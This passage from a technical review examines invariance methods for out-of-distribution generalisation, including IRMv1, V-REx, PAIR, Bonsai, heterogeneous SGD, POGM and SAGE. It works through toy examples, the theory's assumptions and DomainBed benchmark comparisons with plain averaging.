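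Jin and colleagues instead penalise differences in the covariance between predictions and labels. Independent noise in the inputs does not change this covariance, so it is $0.8u+c_ew$ in both the clean and the noisy data. The two environments have the same covariance only if $w=0$, and the model then reaches a loss of 0.1805, almost the same as that of the best invariant predictor on clean data.

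This remedy does not work for label noise. In the previous section's example, with 25% and 15% of the labels wrong, the covariance of a shape-only model is $0.5u$ in one environment and $0.7u$ in the other. The new penalty would therefore discourage using shape too.

Differences in loss can even make a model worse where the data are good. With two environments, V-REx adds $\lambda(L_B-L_A)^2/4$ to the pooled loss. If $L_A$ is the lower loss and $\lambda(L_B-L_A)>1$, a small increase in $L_A$ lowers the total. *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) analyses this problem when one context has reliable feedback and another has noisy feedback. Its remedy treats the reliable context's loss as a constant when computing the penalty's gradient, so the penalty no longer pushes that loss up. This requires knowing which environment has the reliable feedback.

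Small samples have a similar effect because chance makes the environments look slightly different. Kamath and colleagues shifted the accuracy of shape from 75% in all three environments to 75.5%, 74.5% and 74.9%, and shifted the accuracy of colour by similarly small amounts. When they enforced the penalty exactly, the model again predicted only zero. They suggest that λ should grow with the amount of data. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* also reports that IRM's performance depends on sample size and on how common and strong the shortcut is.

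### Why λ starts small

Even when the objective has the right solution, the size of λ creates a problem for training. Suppose the two-weight model has the rates of Colored MNIST, so shape is right on 75% of examples and colour on 80% and 90%. Only two models now have a penalty of zero. One always predicts zero, and the other uses shape alone, with $u=0.5$. With λ = 1,000 and very small steps, gradient descent ends at these weights:

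| Starting weights (shape, colour) | Final weights (shape, colour) |
|---|---|
| (0, 0), untrained | (0.001, 0) |
| (0.5, 0), the invariant solution | (0.54, 0.10) |
| (0.29, 0.60), after plain averaging | (0.54, 0.10) |

In the first row, the penalty is too strong for the model to learn anything. To reach $u=0.5$, the shape weight would have to pass through 0.25, where the penalty adds 3.9 to an objective that starts at 0.5. *From Objectives to What Models Learn* derives a related result for a model whose weight is the product of two layers' weights. Near zero, the IRMv1 penalty depends on the fourth power of those weights, so it is almost flat.

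In the second row, the same penalty is too weak. As in the earlier regression, its gradient is zero at the invariant solution, but the pooled loss still falls if the model starts using the shortcut. Raising λ to 10,000 would reduce the final colour weight to about 0.01.

The third row shows why practitioners keep λ small at first and raise it later. Plain averaging moves the model away from zero, and the strong penalty then removes most of the model's reliance on colour. From then on, training needs much smaller steps, as in the regression.

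Invariance methods fail more easily in real networks. In *Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma*, Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou (2022) trained networks on Colored MNIST with nine methods, including IRMv1, V-REx, Fish and Fishr. Before applying each method, they trained with plain averaging for between 0 and 250 epochs. Without plain averaging, every method failed at all five penalty weights they tried. Too many epochs of plain averaging could lower test accuracy by more than 20 points, and the best number of epochs varied between methods with no consistent pattern.

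A network with too little ordinary training has not yet learned features that the penalty could select from. After too much, it may rely on the shortcut and memorise the exceptions, which leaves the IRMv1 penalty close to zero, as with the two chess books. The two-weight model doesn't show this problem because it can't memorise anything. Zhang and colleagues emphasise the shape of the objective instead. In a similar two-feature problem, they found long, narrow valleys between the solutions, and paths on which the objective first had to rise.

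### Adjusting the penalty during training

*Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) treats the pooled loss and the penalties as separate objectives. A model is Pareto optimal if no other model improves one objective without worsening another. Minimising the loss plus λ times the penalty can miss some of these models, whatever the value of λ. Suppose three models have (loss, penalty) values of (0, 1), (0.6, 0.6) and (1, 0). The middle one is Pareto optimal, but no λ selects it, because it beats the first model only if λ is above 1.5 and the third only if λ is below 0.67.

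In the example with 90% shape accuracy, no adjustment of λ could make IRMv1 work, because the model that uses colour matches the shape-only model's penalty and has a lower loss. Chen and colleagues therefore add the V-REx penalty as a third objective. They prove that this restores the invariant solution in all two-feature problems of this type. Their method, PAIR, works in two phases:

1. Train with plain averaging to lower the pooled loss.
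2. At each later step, recalculate the weights of the three objectives so that their values approach a chosen ratio. In most experiments, the target is an IRMv1 penalty ten billion times smaller than the loss, and a V-REx penalty a hundred times smaller still.

They tested PAIR on the original Colored MNIST and on a version with 90% shape accuracy:

| Method | Test accuracy, original | Test accuracy, modified |
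|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 17.1% | 73.3% |
| IRMv1 | 67.3% | 76.8% |
| V-REx | 68.6% | 82.9% |
| All three objectives, fixed weights | 65.8% | 81.6% |
| PAIR | 69.2% | 83.7% |
| Network trained without colour | 72.2% | 86.5% |

Adjusting the weights during training improved accuracy by 2 to 3 points over fixed weights. But PAIR was less than a point more accurate than V-REx alone, so most of its advantage over IRMv1 on the modified task probably comes from the V-REx penalty. In *RMBRec* (2026), a study of recommendation systems, V-REx also trained more stably than IRMv1.

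Choosing among trained models is a separate difficulty. In one Colored MNIST comparison, Chen and colleagues found that IRMv1 models selected by training-environment accuracy reached only 9.9% accuracy on reversed colours. Taking the penalties into account during selection raised this to 24.2%, still far below chance. A good schedule for λ is therefore not much use if we can't tell which training run produced a good model.

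### Learning more features first

Zhang and colleagues instead try to give the network all the useful features before applying a penalty. Their algorithm, Bonsai, does this in several rounds:

1. Train a network with plain averaging, then divide the training examples into those it classifies correctly and those it gets wrong.
2. Train a new network to lower the loss of whichever group has the higher loss. The first network's features fail on one of the groups, so the new network has to find others.
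3. Divide the examples again using the new network's mistakes, and repeat for a chosen number of rounds.
4. Train a single network to reproduce the answers of all the earlier ones, with a separate last layer for each, so that its shared layers must contain all their features.
5. Train a final classifier on these features, with or without a penalty. The features can also be frozen, so that this last step cannot change them.

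On Colored MNIST, two rounds were enough to find both colour and shape. These are the test accuracies:

| Method | Random start | Plain averaging first | Frozen Bonsai features |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRMv1 | 54.0% | 68.9% | 69.9% |
| V-REx | 53.1% | 69.3% | 69.9% |
| Fishr | 53.9% | 69.2% | 69.4% |
| Koyama-Yamaguchi penalty | 51.8% | 50.7% | 70.0% |
| No penalty | 27.3% | 27.3% | 35.6% |

For IRMv1, V-REx and Fishr, the gain over plain averaging is at most one point. However, Zhang and colleagues chose how long to run plain averaging by looking at the test results, which isn't possible in practice. Bonsai's main benefit here is removing this choice. It also substantially improves results with the Koyama-Yamaguchi penalty, which had barely beaten chance.

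Some other methods assume that the second-easiest feature is the right one. That is true in Colored MNIST, where one such method, Predict then Interpolate, reached 70.9% accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues changed the noise so that shape became more reliable than colour, it fell to 51.0%. V-REx on frozen Bonsai features reached 84.0%, because Bonsai keeps the features from every round and lets the final classifier select among them.

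Rosenfeld and colleagues later argued that plain averaging may already learn enough features, and that only the last layer needs correcting. Zhang and colleagues tested this on Camelyon17, a tumour-detection dataset of tissue images from five hospitals. They trained on three hospitals, chose settings on a fourth and tested on the fifth. IRMv1 reached 70.7% with frozen features from plain averaging, with a standard deviation of 10 points between runs. It reached 79.1% with frozen Bonsai features, with a standard deviation of 2.1, which suggests that plain averaging had not learned enough features, at least on these images.

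A third round lowered IRMv1's accuracy on Camelyon17 to 75.5%, because the new features were less predictive and the final network had to fit them all into the same space.

### Which failures can better training repair?

Starting training at an invariant solution can test whether optimisation is to blame. Zhang and colleagues took a network trained on digits without colour, then continued training it on Colored MNIST with six methods, each at its largest penalty weight. Test accuracy fell with all six as the networks began to use colour. Difficulty in reaching an invariant solution can't explain this, because the networks started at one. Either the penalties were too weak, or the objectives had other solutions that used colour.

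Better training can help when a network gets stuck near zero or has not learned the invariant feature. Bonsai addresses both problems, and PAIR removes the need to set a schedule for λ by hand. Neither can compensate for having too few environments. If two shortcuts can be combined into one that looks reliable in both training countries, a perfect optimiser will find the combination. Only another environment where the combination fails, or outside knowledge about the shortcuts, can rule it out.

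Handling the two-feature example and unequal noise requires a different objective. Bae, Choi and Lee (2021), in *Meta-Learned Invariant Risk Minimization*, try to solve the original two-level problem more directly. They adapt the model to one environment with a gradient step, measure its loss in the others, and adjust the starting weights to lower that loss. They also penalise differences between these losses. Zhang and colleagues show that, for small steps, this method is roughly a mixture of V-REx and Fish. It may therefore avoid the weakness of IRMv1's one-number test, but it is probably still sensitive to unequal noise.

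On Camelyon17, the features mattered much more than the penalty. Plain averaging on frozen Bonsai features, without a penalty, reached 78.6% accuracy, only half a point below IRMv1. The same comparison on Colored MNIST gave 35.6% without a penalty and 69.9% with IRMv1. Learning shape as well as colour was not enough on Colored MNIST, because colour is the better predictor in both training environments.

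## Can training on one environment at a time produce invariance without a penalty?

Training on one environment at a time can produce invariance without a penalty, but only if the gradient steps are large and the shortcut helps in some training environments and hurts in others. *The Implicit Bias of Heterogeneity towards Invariance* (Xu, Gu and Fang, 2024) proves this for a model that recovers a hidden matrix. There is little evidence that it works in deep networks.

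### How large steps shrink a shortcut

Suppose a model has a separate weight $u$ for each feature and its prediction depends on $u^2$. Let $s$ be the strength of the feature's relation to the label in the current environment, with a negative value if the feature points to the wrong label. With the loss $\tfrac14(u^2-s)^2$, a gradient step is

$$u\leftarrow u\,\big(1+\eta\,(s-u^2)\big).$$

While $u$ is close to zero, each step multiplies it by about $1+\eta s$.

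Let the invariant feature have strength 1 everywhere, and let the shortcut have strength 3 in environment A and −1 in environment B. If training alternates between the two with $\eta=0.9$, the shortcut's weight is multiplied by 3.7 and then by 0.1. Pooled training uses the shortcut's average strength, which is 1, so it cannot tell the two features apart. These are the changes over two steps:

| Batches | Step size | Shortcut | Invariant feature |
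|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating | 0.9 | × 0.37 | × 3.61 |
| Pooled | 0.9 | × 3.61 | × 3.61 |
| Alternating | 0.1 | × 1.17 | × 1.21 |
| Pooled | 0.1 | × 1.21 | × 1.21 |

If both weights start at 0.001, alternating training with the larger step size brings the invariant weight to 0.92 after 11 steps. The shortcut's weight is below 0.00001 after 10 steps. The invariant weight grows as fast as it does in pooled training, so in this example invariance does not slow learning.

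Multiplying out the factors shows why the step size matters:

$$\text{shortcut: }(1+3\eta)(1-\eta)=1+2\eta-3\eta^2,\qquad\text{invariant feature: }(1+\eta)^2=1+2\eta+\eta^2.$$

The two differ only in the $\eta^2$ term, which is negligible for small steps. The −3 is the product of the shortcut's two strengths, and it is negative because the environments' gradients conflict. The same kind of term rewards matching gradients in Fish, which also trains on environments in turn.

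The step size $\eta$ must be above ⅔ for the shortcut to shrink and below 1 for the invariant weight to settle at 1, which is a fairly narrow range even in this simple example.

The effect also depends on the gradient being proportional to the weight. If the prediction used a linear weight $w$ with the loss $\tfrac12(w-s)^2$, the same alternating steps would make the shortcut's weight swing between 2.64 and −0.64, with an average of 1, the value that pooled training gives. Networks with several layers multiply weights together, so their gradients can behave more like those of $u^2$.

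### Recovering a hidden matrix

Xu and colleagues study a larger version of this model, known as matrix sensing. Each example consists of a random $d\times d$ matrix $X$ and a label $y$, which is a weighted sum of the entries of $X$. The weights form a hidden matrix with an invariant part and a part that changes with the environment:

$$y=\langle X,A^*\rangle+\langle X,A_e\rangle,\qquad A^*=U^*U^{*\top},\qquad A_e=V^*\Sigma_eV^{*\top}.$$

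Here $\langle X,A\rangle$ is the sum of the products of matching entries of $X$ and $A$. The columns of $U^*$ are the invariant directions, all with strength 1. The columns of $V^*$ are the shortcut directions, and the diagonal of $\Sigma_e$ gives their strengths in environment $e$.

The model estimates the hidden matrix as $UU^\top$, where $U$ is a $d\times d$ matrix that starts as a tiny multiple $\alpha$ of the identity. Xu and colleagues compare two ways of training it on the ordinary squared error:

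- HeteroSGD picks an environment at random for each step and takes the whole batch from it.
- Pooled SGD picks an environment at random for each example, so every batch is a mixture.

With a large batch, a HeteroSGD step is approximately

$$U\leftarrow U-\eta\,\big(UU^\top-A^*-A_e\big)\,U,$$

which is the matrix form of the one-weight update. Pooled SGD replaces $A_e$ with its average over the environments.

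Xu and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, HeteroSGD ends close to $A^*$ with probability above 0.99 after a number of steps proportional to $\log(1/\alpha)/\eta$. In the first phase, the invariant part grows from almost nothing to a substantial size while the shortcut fluctuates at a low level. The invariant part then approaches its correct value in the second phase. If the strengths and the numbers of directions stay fixed, the final error is at most proportional to $\log d\,\sqrt{d/m}$ for batches of $m$ examples, so larger batches lower this bound.

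The result for pooled SGD covers shortcuts that have an average strength of 1 and are perpendicular to the invariant directions. The model then approaches $U^*U^{*\top}+V^*V^{*\top}$, which contains the average shortcut at full strength. The model is also provably never close to $A^*$ during the run, so stopping early would not help.

### What the simulations show

The main simulations use $d = 100$, with one invariant direction and one shortcut direction. The shortcut's strength is either $1+M$ or $1-M$, so $M$ measures how much the environments differ. Each batch has 8,000 examples, $\alpha$ is 0.001, and the default step size is 0.05.

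The model learned both parts when $M$ was small, and the shortcut started to disappear at around $M=5$. In a second set of runs, the model learned both parts with small steps and eliminated the shortcut at step sizes of 0.05 and above. In a third comparison, with three invariant directions and two shortcut directions, HeteroSGD suppressed the shortcuts, while pooled SGD learned both kinds of direction together, even though its batches were twice as large.

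The one-weight formula gives a slightly higher threshold. Over one step in each environment, it multiplies the shortcut's weight by

$$(1+\eta)^2-\eta^2M^2.$$

At $\eta=0.05$, this is below 1 only if $M$ exceeds 6.4. At $M=5$, the shortcut's weight typically still grows by 2% per step, compared with 5% for the invariant weight. After about 140 steps, the invariant weight is close to 1 and the shortcut's weight is only about 0.016. After about 350 steps, the shortcut's weight could also be large, so some of the success near the threshold may depend on when training stops.

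### The gap between the theorem and the simulations

The theorem requires much stronger variation than the simulations did. It uses two constants. $M_1$ is an upper bound on the size of the shortcut's strength in any environment, and $M_2$ is a lower bound on the variance of that strength divided by one plus the size of its mean. The step size must satisfy

$$\frac{24}{M_2}<\eta<\frac{1}{64M_1}.$$

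Such a step size exists only if $M_2>24\times64\,M_1=1{,}536\,M_1$. Xu and colleagues assume only that $M_1$ is smaller than an unspecified constant times $M_2$, so the factor of 1,536 does not appear in their paper.

In the simulations at $M=5$, the largest strength is 6, the variance is 25 and the mean is 1. The theorem would require a step size both above 1.92 and below 0.0026, which is impossible. With strengths of $1\pm M$, a step size can satisfy both bounds only if $M$ is above about 3,073.

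The theorem also requires a very small step size. At the smallest permitted $M$, $\eta$ is about 0.000005, and no step changes the shortcut's weight by more than about 1.6% while that weight is small. With $d=100$ and the largest starting value the theorem allows, 0.0001, the invariant weight would need about 1.8 million steps to grow to full size. Pooled training depends only on the average strength, so with large enough batches it could use $\eta=0.5$ and take about 23 steps, but it would also learn the shortcut.

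The successful simulations suggest that the proof's constants are much larger than necessary. The theorem does not explain those runs, and we can't use it to choose a step size for a real problem.

### A shortcut has to do harm somewhere

A more serious limitation follows from the factor $1+\eta s$. It is below 1 only if $s$ is negative, so a shortcut that never points to the wrong label on balance cannot shrink from a small starting weight. The theorem's condition on variation excludes such shortcuts. If the strengths lie between 0 and $M_1$, their variance is at most $M_1$ times their mean, so $M_2$ is always smaller than $M_1$.

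This rules out the cows-on-grass example, where colour's agreement rates of 80% and 90% correspond to strengths of 0.6 and 0.8. Training on either country makes the colour weight grow, and $u^2$ ends near 0.7, the same weight plain averaging gives. Colored MNIST has the same agreement rates, so by the same reasoning, single-environment batches probably would not remove colour there either.

Adding a third country where colour is right only 10% of the time, giving it a strength of −0.8 there, would change the result. At $\eta=0.9$, one step in each country would then reduce the colour weight by about a quarter. But pooled training would also rely less on colour, because colour's average strength would fall to 0.2.

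The method does not help with the two second-hand chess books either. The factor for the red arrows is above 1 in one book and exactly 1 in the other, so alternating between the books lets the arrows' weight grow. An AND-mask would prevent that growth.

### Overlapping features and lucky runs

The theorem also assumes that the invariant and shortcut directions are nearly perpendicular. Random directions in a high-dimensional space usually are, but real features may not be. In the earlier regression, for example, the shortcut $X_2$ is correlated with the cause $X_1$.

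If the directions overlap, a single environment's gradient can push the model away from the invariant solution even after the model has reached it. If the two features in the alternating example are 45 degrees apart, the direction that grows fastest early in training swings by about 28 degrees between steps, so the model doesn't settle on the invariant direction.

The shortcut directions must also stay almost the same in every environment, and only their strengths may change. Xu and colleagues report that recovery fails in toy examples and experiments when the environments mix the shortcut directions as strongly as they rescale them.

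The random choice of environments also complicates the proof. At $\eta=0.9$ the average of the two factors is 1.9, so the *expected* weight on the shortcut grows as fast as the invariant weight. In a typical run the shortcut weight still shrinks, because the geometric mean of the factors is only 0.61. The expected value grows because of a few runs in which environment A comes up unusually often. The proof therefore tracks the shortcut weight raised to the power ⅔, which gives those rare runs less influence.

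Early stopping leaves less time for a long run of steps in one environment. With finite batches, measurement errors keep the shortcut's weight from shrinking to zero. If the weight never falls below 0.001, five consecutive steps in environment A raise it to nearly 0.7, and the updates can then become unstable. When the two environments are equally likely, such a run takes 62 steps to appear on average, while the invariant weight approaches 1 in about 11 steps. Strict alternation avoids these runs, but training for a long time on one environment before moving to the next creates them.

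### Mixed batches and momentum

Xu and colleagues suggest that this effect may partly explain why special methods for invariance are often unnecessary in practice. However, ordinary training shuffles the examples, so its batches resemble those of pooled SGD. In federated learning, each client could supply single-environment batches, but a server that averages the clients' updates after every step would pool the environments again.

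The mix of environments varies more between batches when the batches are smaller, but this did not produce invariance in simulations by Xu and colleagues. With 80 examples per batch, a 30 by 30 matrix and shortcut strengths of 4.5 and −3.5, pooled SGD stayed far from both the invariant solution and the solution that includes the average shortcut. Small batches also add measurement noise, which disturbs the invariant part of the solution too. Xu and colleagues leave a theory of small batches to future work.

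Momentum can undo the benefit of separate batches because it averages the gradients of successive steps. Suppose each step follows a running average equal to 0.9 times the previous average plus 0.1 times the new gradient, a common setting. In the alternating example with $\eta=0.9$, the shortcut's weight then grows 1.63-fold every two steps, almost as fast as the invariant weight, which grows 1.68-fold. The shortcut's weight would shrink again only with a much larger step size.

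### Evidence from neural networks

Xu and colleagues extend their proof to a network with one hidden layer, in which each neuron squares its weighted sum of the inputs. This network is equivalent to the matrix model with $X=xx^\top$. But this proof modifies SGD to ignore examples on which the network's output is very large, and to rescale the weights using the size of the true signal in each environment. A practitioner would not know that size, though Xu and colleagues expect an estimate to work.

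In *Benchmarking Cross-Domain Audio-Visual Deception Detection*, Guo, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained deep networks to detect lying from video and sound. The environments were separate datasets, including court recordings, laboratory interviews and a game show. The researchers compared batches that mixed the datasets, batches that alternated between them, and training on one dataset after another.

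Mixed batches gave the best average accuracy on an unseen dataset, 59.69%, when combined with a method that matches gradients between the parts of the network that process sound and images. Without that method, the best average was 59.13%. These results don't suggest that separate batches are better, but they are only weak evidence against the theory, because the differences are small and the experiment was not designed to test whether large steps suppress a known shortcut.

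Large steps can reduce reliance on shortcuts even with ordinary mixed batches. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) varied the step size on artificial tasks, photographs and altered images. In one task, the label was the digit on the left of an image, and a brighter digit on the right matched it in 97.5% of the training images. Networks trained with larger steps relied more on the left digit and did better on images where the two digits were unrelated.

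Barsbey and colleagues found a similar benefit across several datasets, network types and optimisers, and they trace it to confident mistakes on the exceptions. These mistakes produce large gradients, which can have a strong effect when the steps are also large. Unlike the mechanism of Xu and colleagues, this one needs exceptions within the training data but no separate environments. In the tasks Barsbey and colleagues study, the invariant feature predicts the label perfectly, so their results may not carry over to noisy labels.

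The benefit of a large step also depends on the optimiser. Zhang and Liu (2026), in *When the Preconditioning Exponent Turns Negative*, trained a linear classifier on one environment at a time and tested each model on four environments. The environments differed only in the shortcut's correlation with the label, which ranged from 0.9 to −0.5. Their optimiser divides each parameter's update by a running average of its squared gradient, raised to a power $a$. Setting $a=\tfrac12$ gives Adam, $a=0$ gives ordinary momentum, and a negative $a$ makes updates smaller for parameters with small gradients.

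As the step size rose from 0.0001 to 0.01, the value of $a$ that gave the best accuracy in other environments fell by about 0.3 for each tenfold increase. At the largest step size, the best value was between −0.05 and −0.30, depending on the training environment. These negative values improved average accuracy by less than one percentage point over the best non-negative setting, and Zhang and Liu ran each configuration only once. In 92% of the runs, the best model came from the last epoch, so longer training might have changed the results.

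At that step size, using validation data from the training environment to choose $a$ would have led to the wrong value. Values between 0.10 and 0.25 did best on that data in all four cases, but accuracy in the other environments was highest at negative values.

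## Do these methods beat plain averaging on realistic benchmarks?

Most of these methods score within three points of plain averaging on collections of real photographs, and several score below it. The methods clearly beat plain averaging when the data contain a strong shortcut that is more reliable in some training environments than in others, although researchers often used test data to choose the settings in those experiments.

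### How a fair test works

The usual benchmark is DomainBed, a set of image collections with a shared training program. Each collection contains several environments. PACS, for example, has photographs, art, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object. Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching*, describe a typical test:

1. Set one environment aside, such as the sketches.
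2. Use 80% of each environment's data for training and keep 20% for choosing settings.
3. Train every method with 20 random combinations of settings, for the same number of steps.
4. Choose one of the 20 models and measure its accuracy on the environment set aside.
5. Repeat with each of the other environments set aside and with new random seeds, then average the results.

With three seeds, PACS alone takes 4 × 20 × 3 = 240 training runs per method.

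There are two common ways to choose the model in step 4. Training-domain selection picks the model that does best on the 20% of data held back from the training environments. Test-domain selection picks the model that does best on data from the environment set aside, so it shows what a method could achieve with ideal settings. That may be much better than what a user without that data would get.

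Because every method gets the same 20 random tries, extra settings also put a method at a disadvantage. If only a fifth of each extra setting's range works well, the chance that no try lands in the good range for all of them is about 1% with one extra setting and 44% with two.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, two of the inventors of invariant risk minimisation (IRM), introduced the DomainBed benchmark in 2020. Earlier papers had used different datasets, networks and ways of choosing models, so their reported gains were hard to compare. On DomainBed, plain averaging matched the specialised methods when it was tuned as carefully as they were.

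WILDS, a second benchmark released in 2021, collects changes that occur naturally, such as those between hospitals. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) reports that the benchmark's creators found no consistent advantage for IRM over standard training there either.

### DomainBed scores since 2020

Do and colleagues compare 17 existing methods with their own, Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching (POGM). These are some of their accuracies in per cent, with standard errors, under test-domain selection:

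| Method | Colored MNIST | VLCS | PACS | OfficeHome | Terra Incognita | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 57.8 ± 0.2 | 77.6 ± 0.3 | 86.7 ± 0.3 | 66.4 ± 0.5 | 53.0 ± 0.3 | 41.3 ± 0.1 |
| AND-mask | 58.6 ± 0.4 | 76.4 ± 0.4 | 86.4 ± 0.4 | 66.1 ± 0.2 | 49.8 ± 0.4 | 37.9 ± 0.6 |
| SAND-mask | 62.3 ± 1.0 | 76.2 ± 0.5 | 85.9 ± 0.4 | 65.9 ± 0.5 | 50.2 ± 0.1 | 32.2 ± 0.6 |
| V-REx | 67.0 ± 1.3 | 78.1 ± 0.2 | 87.2 ± 0.6 | 65.7 ± 0.3 | 51.4 ± 0.5 | 30.1 ± 3.7 |
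| Fish | 61.8 ± 0.8 | 77.8 ± 0.6 | 85.8 ± 0.6 | 66.0 ± 2.9 | 50.8 ± 0.4 | 43.4 ± 0.3 |
| Fishr | 68.8 ± 1.4 | 78.2 ± 0.2 | 86.9 ± 0.2 | 68.2 ± 0.2 | 53.6 ± 0.4 | 41.8 ± 0.2 |
| POGM | 66.3 ± 1.2 | 82.0 ± 0.1 | 88.4 ± 0.5 | 70.0 ± 0.3 | 54.8 ± 0.5 | 42.6 ± 0.2 |

According to Do and colleagues, IRM does poorly on the real datasets, but they report no scores for it. The most similar method with scores is V-REx, which also uses a penalty. Terra Incognita contains the camera-trap photographs from the first section. On a seventh dataset, rotated digits, every method in the table scores between 97.4% and 97.9%.

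Fishr averages 70.8% across all seven collections, compared with 68.7% for plain averaging. Three quarters of that lead comes from Colored MNIST, where the shortcut is artificial and strong. Over the other five collections in the table, the averages are 65.7% for Fishr, 65.0% for plain averaging, 64.8% for Fish, 63.3% for the AND-mask, 62.5% for V-REx and 62.1% for the SAND-mask.

V-REx and the two masks fall furthest behind plain averaging on DomainNet, the largest collection, with about 0.6 million images in 345 classes. All methods train for the same number of steps, so a slow method may not have finished learning. The comparison does not include longer runs that could test this.

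### Does steadier gradient matching help?

POGM was motivated by measurements of how Fish and Fishr behave during training. In each round, Do and colleagues measured the angle between the direction the model moved and the direction each environment alone would have moved it. On Colored MNIST and PACS, these angles fluctuated considerably under Fish. Do and colleagues attribute this to Fish visiting the environments one after another, which pulls each round towards particular environments.

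Fishr instead started slowly. On VLCS, its angles to the environments' gradients were still poor between about step 500 and step 5,000, and later resembled those of plain averaging. The evidence for both problems comes from plots for a few datasets, and it does not establish how much either problem reduces accuracy.

POGM tries to avoid both problems by training on the environments separately and combining the results:

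1. From the same starting point, train one copy of the model on each environment for a few steps, and record its movement $h_e$.
2. Average the movements to get $\bar h$.
3. Find the weighted average $h_\pi=\sum_e\pi_eh_e$, with non-negative weights that sum to one, that minimises $h_\pi\cdot\bar h+\sqrt\kappa\,\|\bar h\|\,\|h_\pi\|$.
4. Move the original model in the direction

$$\bar h+\sqrt\kappa\,\frac{\|\bar h\|}{\|h_\pi\|}\,h_\pi.$$

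Step 3 finds the mixture of environments that the average movement helps least, and step 4 leans towards it. The setting $\kappa$ limits how far the result can stray from plain averaging, and $\kappa=0$ gives plain averaging itself. (The published theorem has $\kappa$ in the last formula, but its proof leads to $\sqrt\kappa$.)

POGM does not remove the shortcuts in this report's two running examples. In the two chess books, the average movement helps both books equally, so $h_\pi$ equals $\bar h$. With $\kappa=0.5$, POGM therefore moves in the same direction as plain averaging, but 1.7 times as far, and learns the same patchwork of arrows and notes. In the model of cows on grass, the weight on colour ends at 0.7, as it does with plain averaging.

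POGM still has the highest average in the comparison over all seven collections, at 71.7%. It beats plain averaging by 8.5 points on Colored MNIST and by 1.3 to 4.4 points on the other five collections in the table, but its lead depends on tuning. With a step size of 0.01 in step 4, the paper's listed default, its average was 68.3%, slightly below plain averaging. With a step size of 0.5, it was 70.5%.

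The theory behind POGM covers only test environments that are mixtures of the training environments, which excludes the most worrying cases. For example, if grass identifies cows 80% of the time in one training country and 90% in another, the rate in any mixture of the two is between 80% and 90%. The theory therefore doesn't cover a country where the rate is 10%.

### Flat minima and gradient agreement

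A minimum is flat if the loss rises slowly around it. In *Flatness and Gradient Alignment Are Both Necessary*, Ballas and Diou (2026) argue that a training method should look for flat minima where the environments' gradients also agree.

Their theorem treats the $E$ training environments as a random sample from a larger population. Let $R(\theta)$ be the average loss over that population, $\theta^*$ its minimum, and $\hat\theta$ the minimum of the pooled training loss. They add random noise $\xi$ with variance $\sigma^2$ to each parameter, to represent imprecise training. For many environments and little noise, the expected extra loss is

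$$\mathbb E\big[R(\hat\theta+\xi)\big]-R(\theta^*)\approx\frac{1}{2E}\operatorname{tr}\big(\bar H^{-1}\Sigma\big)+\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\operatorname{tr}\big(\bar H\big).$$

Here $\bar H$ is the average Hessian at $\theta^*$, $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the environments' gradients there, and tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix.

The first term arises because a small sample of environments is unrepresentative. At $\theta^*$, the gradient averaged over the whole population is zero, but the average $\hat g$ over the sample is not. The pooled minimum is therefore offset from $\theta^*$ by about $-\bar H^{-1}\hat g$, which raises the population loss by $\tfrac12\hat g^\top\bar H^{-1}\hat g$. Since $\hat g$ has covariance $\Sigma/E$, averaging this increase over samples gives the first term. The second term is the average increase due to the noise, $\tfrac12\xi^\top\bar H\xi$.

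Higher curvature shrinks the disagreement term and increases the noise term. For a single weight with three environments, a gradient variance of 0.04 and $\sigma=0.1$, raising the curvature from 1 to 4 lowers the disagreement term from 0.0067 to 0.0017 and raises the noise term from 0.005 to 0.02.

Ballas and Diou show that a small $\operatorname{tr}(\bar H)$ does not guarantee a small $\operatorname{tr}(\bar H^{-1}\Sigma)$, or the reverse. In one of their two-parameter problems, both curvatures are 0.05 and the two environments' gradients at the minimum are +1 and −1 in one direction. The minimum is very flat, with $\operatorname{tr}(\bar H)=0.1$, but $\operatorname{tr}(\bar H^{-1}\Sigma)=20$. With curvatures of 5 and a gradient variance of ½, $\operatorname{tr}(\bar H)$ is 10 and $\operatorname{tr}(\bar H^{-1}\Sigma)$ is 0.1.

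This is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The examples compare different problems, each with only one minimum, so within any one problem a training rule has no flatter or better-aligned minimum to choose. The theorem also measures the distance from the best *average* loss, and the model with the best average loss may use a shortcut. If colour has an average strength of 0.7 across all countries, $\theta^*$ itself has a weight of 0.7 on colour. Ballas and Diou acknowledge that the theorem does not determine which minimum training reaches, and that it motivates their algorithm without proving that the algorithm works.

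The algorithm, SAGE, builds on sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which looks for flat minima by computing the gradient at a nearby point where the loss is higher. Each step of SAGE works like this:

1. Compute each environment's gradient and the average cosine similarity $S$ over all pairs.
2. Move the weights a little way uphill. For a weight matrix $W$ whose gradient has the singular value decomposition $UDV^\top$, the move is $\rho\,\|W\|\,UV^\top$. Leaving out $D$ makes the move equally large in every direction that the gradient contains.
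3. Compute the pooled gradient at this new point, then return to the original weights.
4. Add noise to that gradient before passing it to the optimiser:

$$g=\nabla L(\theta+\epsilon)+\gamma\,(1-S)\,\xi,\qquad \xi\sim N(0,I),$$

where $\epsilon$ is the move from step 2 and $\xi$ is now standard normal noise.

The noise is zero when all the gradients point the same way. Its scale is $\gamma$ when they are perpendicular and $2\gamma$ when two environments' gradients directly oppose each other. Ballas and Diou intend the noise to drive the model out of regions where the environments disagree. In the cow example, the countries' gradients agree while the model is learning the shortcut, so no noise disrupts the learning. In the chess books, the noise starts at $0.9\gamma$, but it has no preferred direction, so it is as likely to push the model towards the arrows as towards chess.

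With models selected on held-out data from the training domains, SAGE averaged 78.9% accuracy across five DomainBed datasets, compared with 75.5% for plain averaging, 75.6% for IRM and 76.2% for SAM. Ballas and Diou list Fish's average as 75.0%, but the five scores they list for it average 76.3%. They give no error bars, and they took the earlier methods' scores from another paper, so part of SAGE's lead could come from differences in training.

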